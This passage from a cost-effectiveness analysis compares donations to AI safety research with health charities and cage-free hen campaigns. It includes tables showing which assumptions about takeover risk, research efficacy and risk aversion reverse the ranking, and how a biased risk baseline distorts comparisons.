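| 2 | 35 | 20,000 |

The ranking reverses at a power of about 1.34, so even a moderate aversion to making no difference favours health. One objection is that this aversion concerns the donor more than the people at risk, who benefit equally whoever saves them. A thousand such donors might each refuse to fund a programme that would greatly help the world if they all supported it.

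Other donors want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, whoever causes or prevents them. This attitude favours AI safety. To a donor who weights humanity's survival by the square of its probability, raising that probability slightly from 90.1% is worth about 1.8 times as much as it is to a donor with no aversion to risk. Two donors who both call themselves cautious can therefore support opposite causes.

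If the comparison includes animals, AI safety also competes with campaigns to free egg-laying hens from cages. These campaigns did well under nearly every attitude to risk in Rethink Priorities' analysis, though this depends on how much a hen's suffering counts compared with a person's. So even if AI safety does more good per dollar than malaria nets, it may not be the best use of a donor's money.

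### Which inputs reverse the ranking

The next table starts from the corrected cost of $190 per life saved and changes one input at a time. The last column gives the value of that input at which AI safety would cost as much per life saved as health charities that save a life for $3,500 to $5,500.

| Input | Value in the example | Where the ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | 9.9% | Below 0.3–0.5% |
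| Share of that risk research could remove | 50% | Below 2–3% |
| Share of humanity a takeover would kill | 100% | Below 3–5% |
| Chance that the work helps rather than harms | 100% | Below about 52% |
| Power applied to the probability of success | 1 | Above about 1.34 |

Most of these changes are large, but several smaller ones together have the same effect. Suppose the remaining risk is 3%, research could remove 15% of it, a takeover would kill half of humanity, and the work has an 80% chance of helping and a 20% chance of harming. The cost then rises to about $6,900 per life saved, and the health charities save more lives per dollar.

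A biased baseline is hard to spot by looking only at AI projects. If an estimator derives the remaining risk from a baseline that is ten times too high, every AI safety project looks ten times better than it is, and their order stays the same. The error becomes visible only in comparisons with something outside AI, and only where the margin is smaller than the error. The table compares a baseline of 16.7% with one of 1.67%, keeping the proportion of risk that alignment work removes the same:

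| Comparison | Baseline 16.7% | Baseline 1.67% | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor choosing between AI safety and health | $190 a life | $1,900 a life | No |
| The same donor, if a takeover kills half of humanity and research could remove a quarter of the risk | $750 a life | $7,500 a life | Yes |
| US government counting only American lives | $4,500 a life | $45,000 a life | No |
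| Jones's model with the full cost counted | Spend about 21% of output a year | Spend nothing | Yes |
| Long-term value of removing 1% of this century's risk, if the danger never falls | 0.01 centuries | 0.01 centuries | No |
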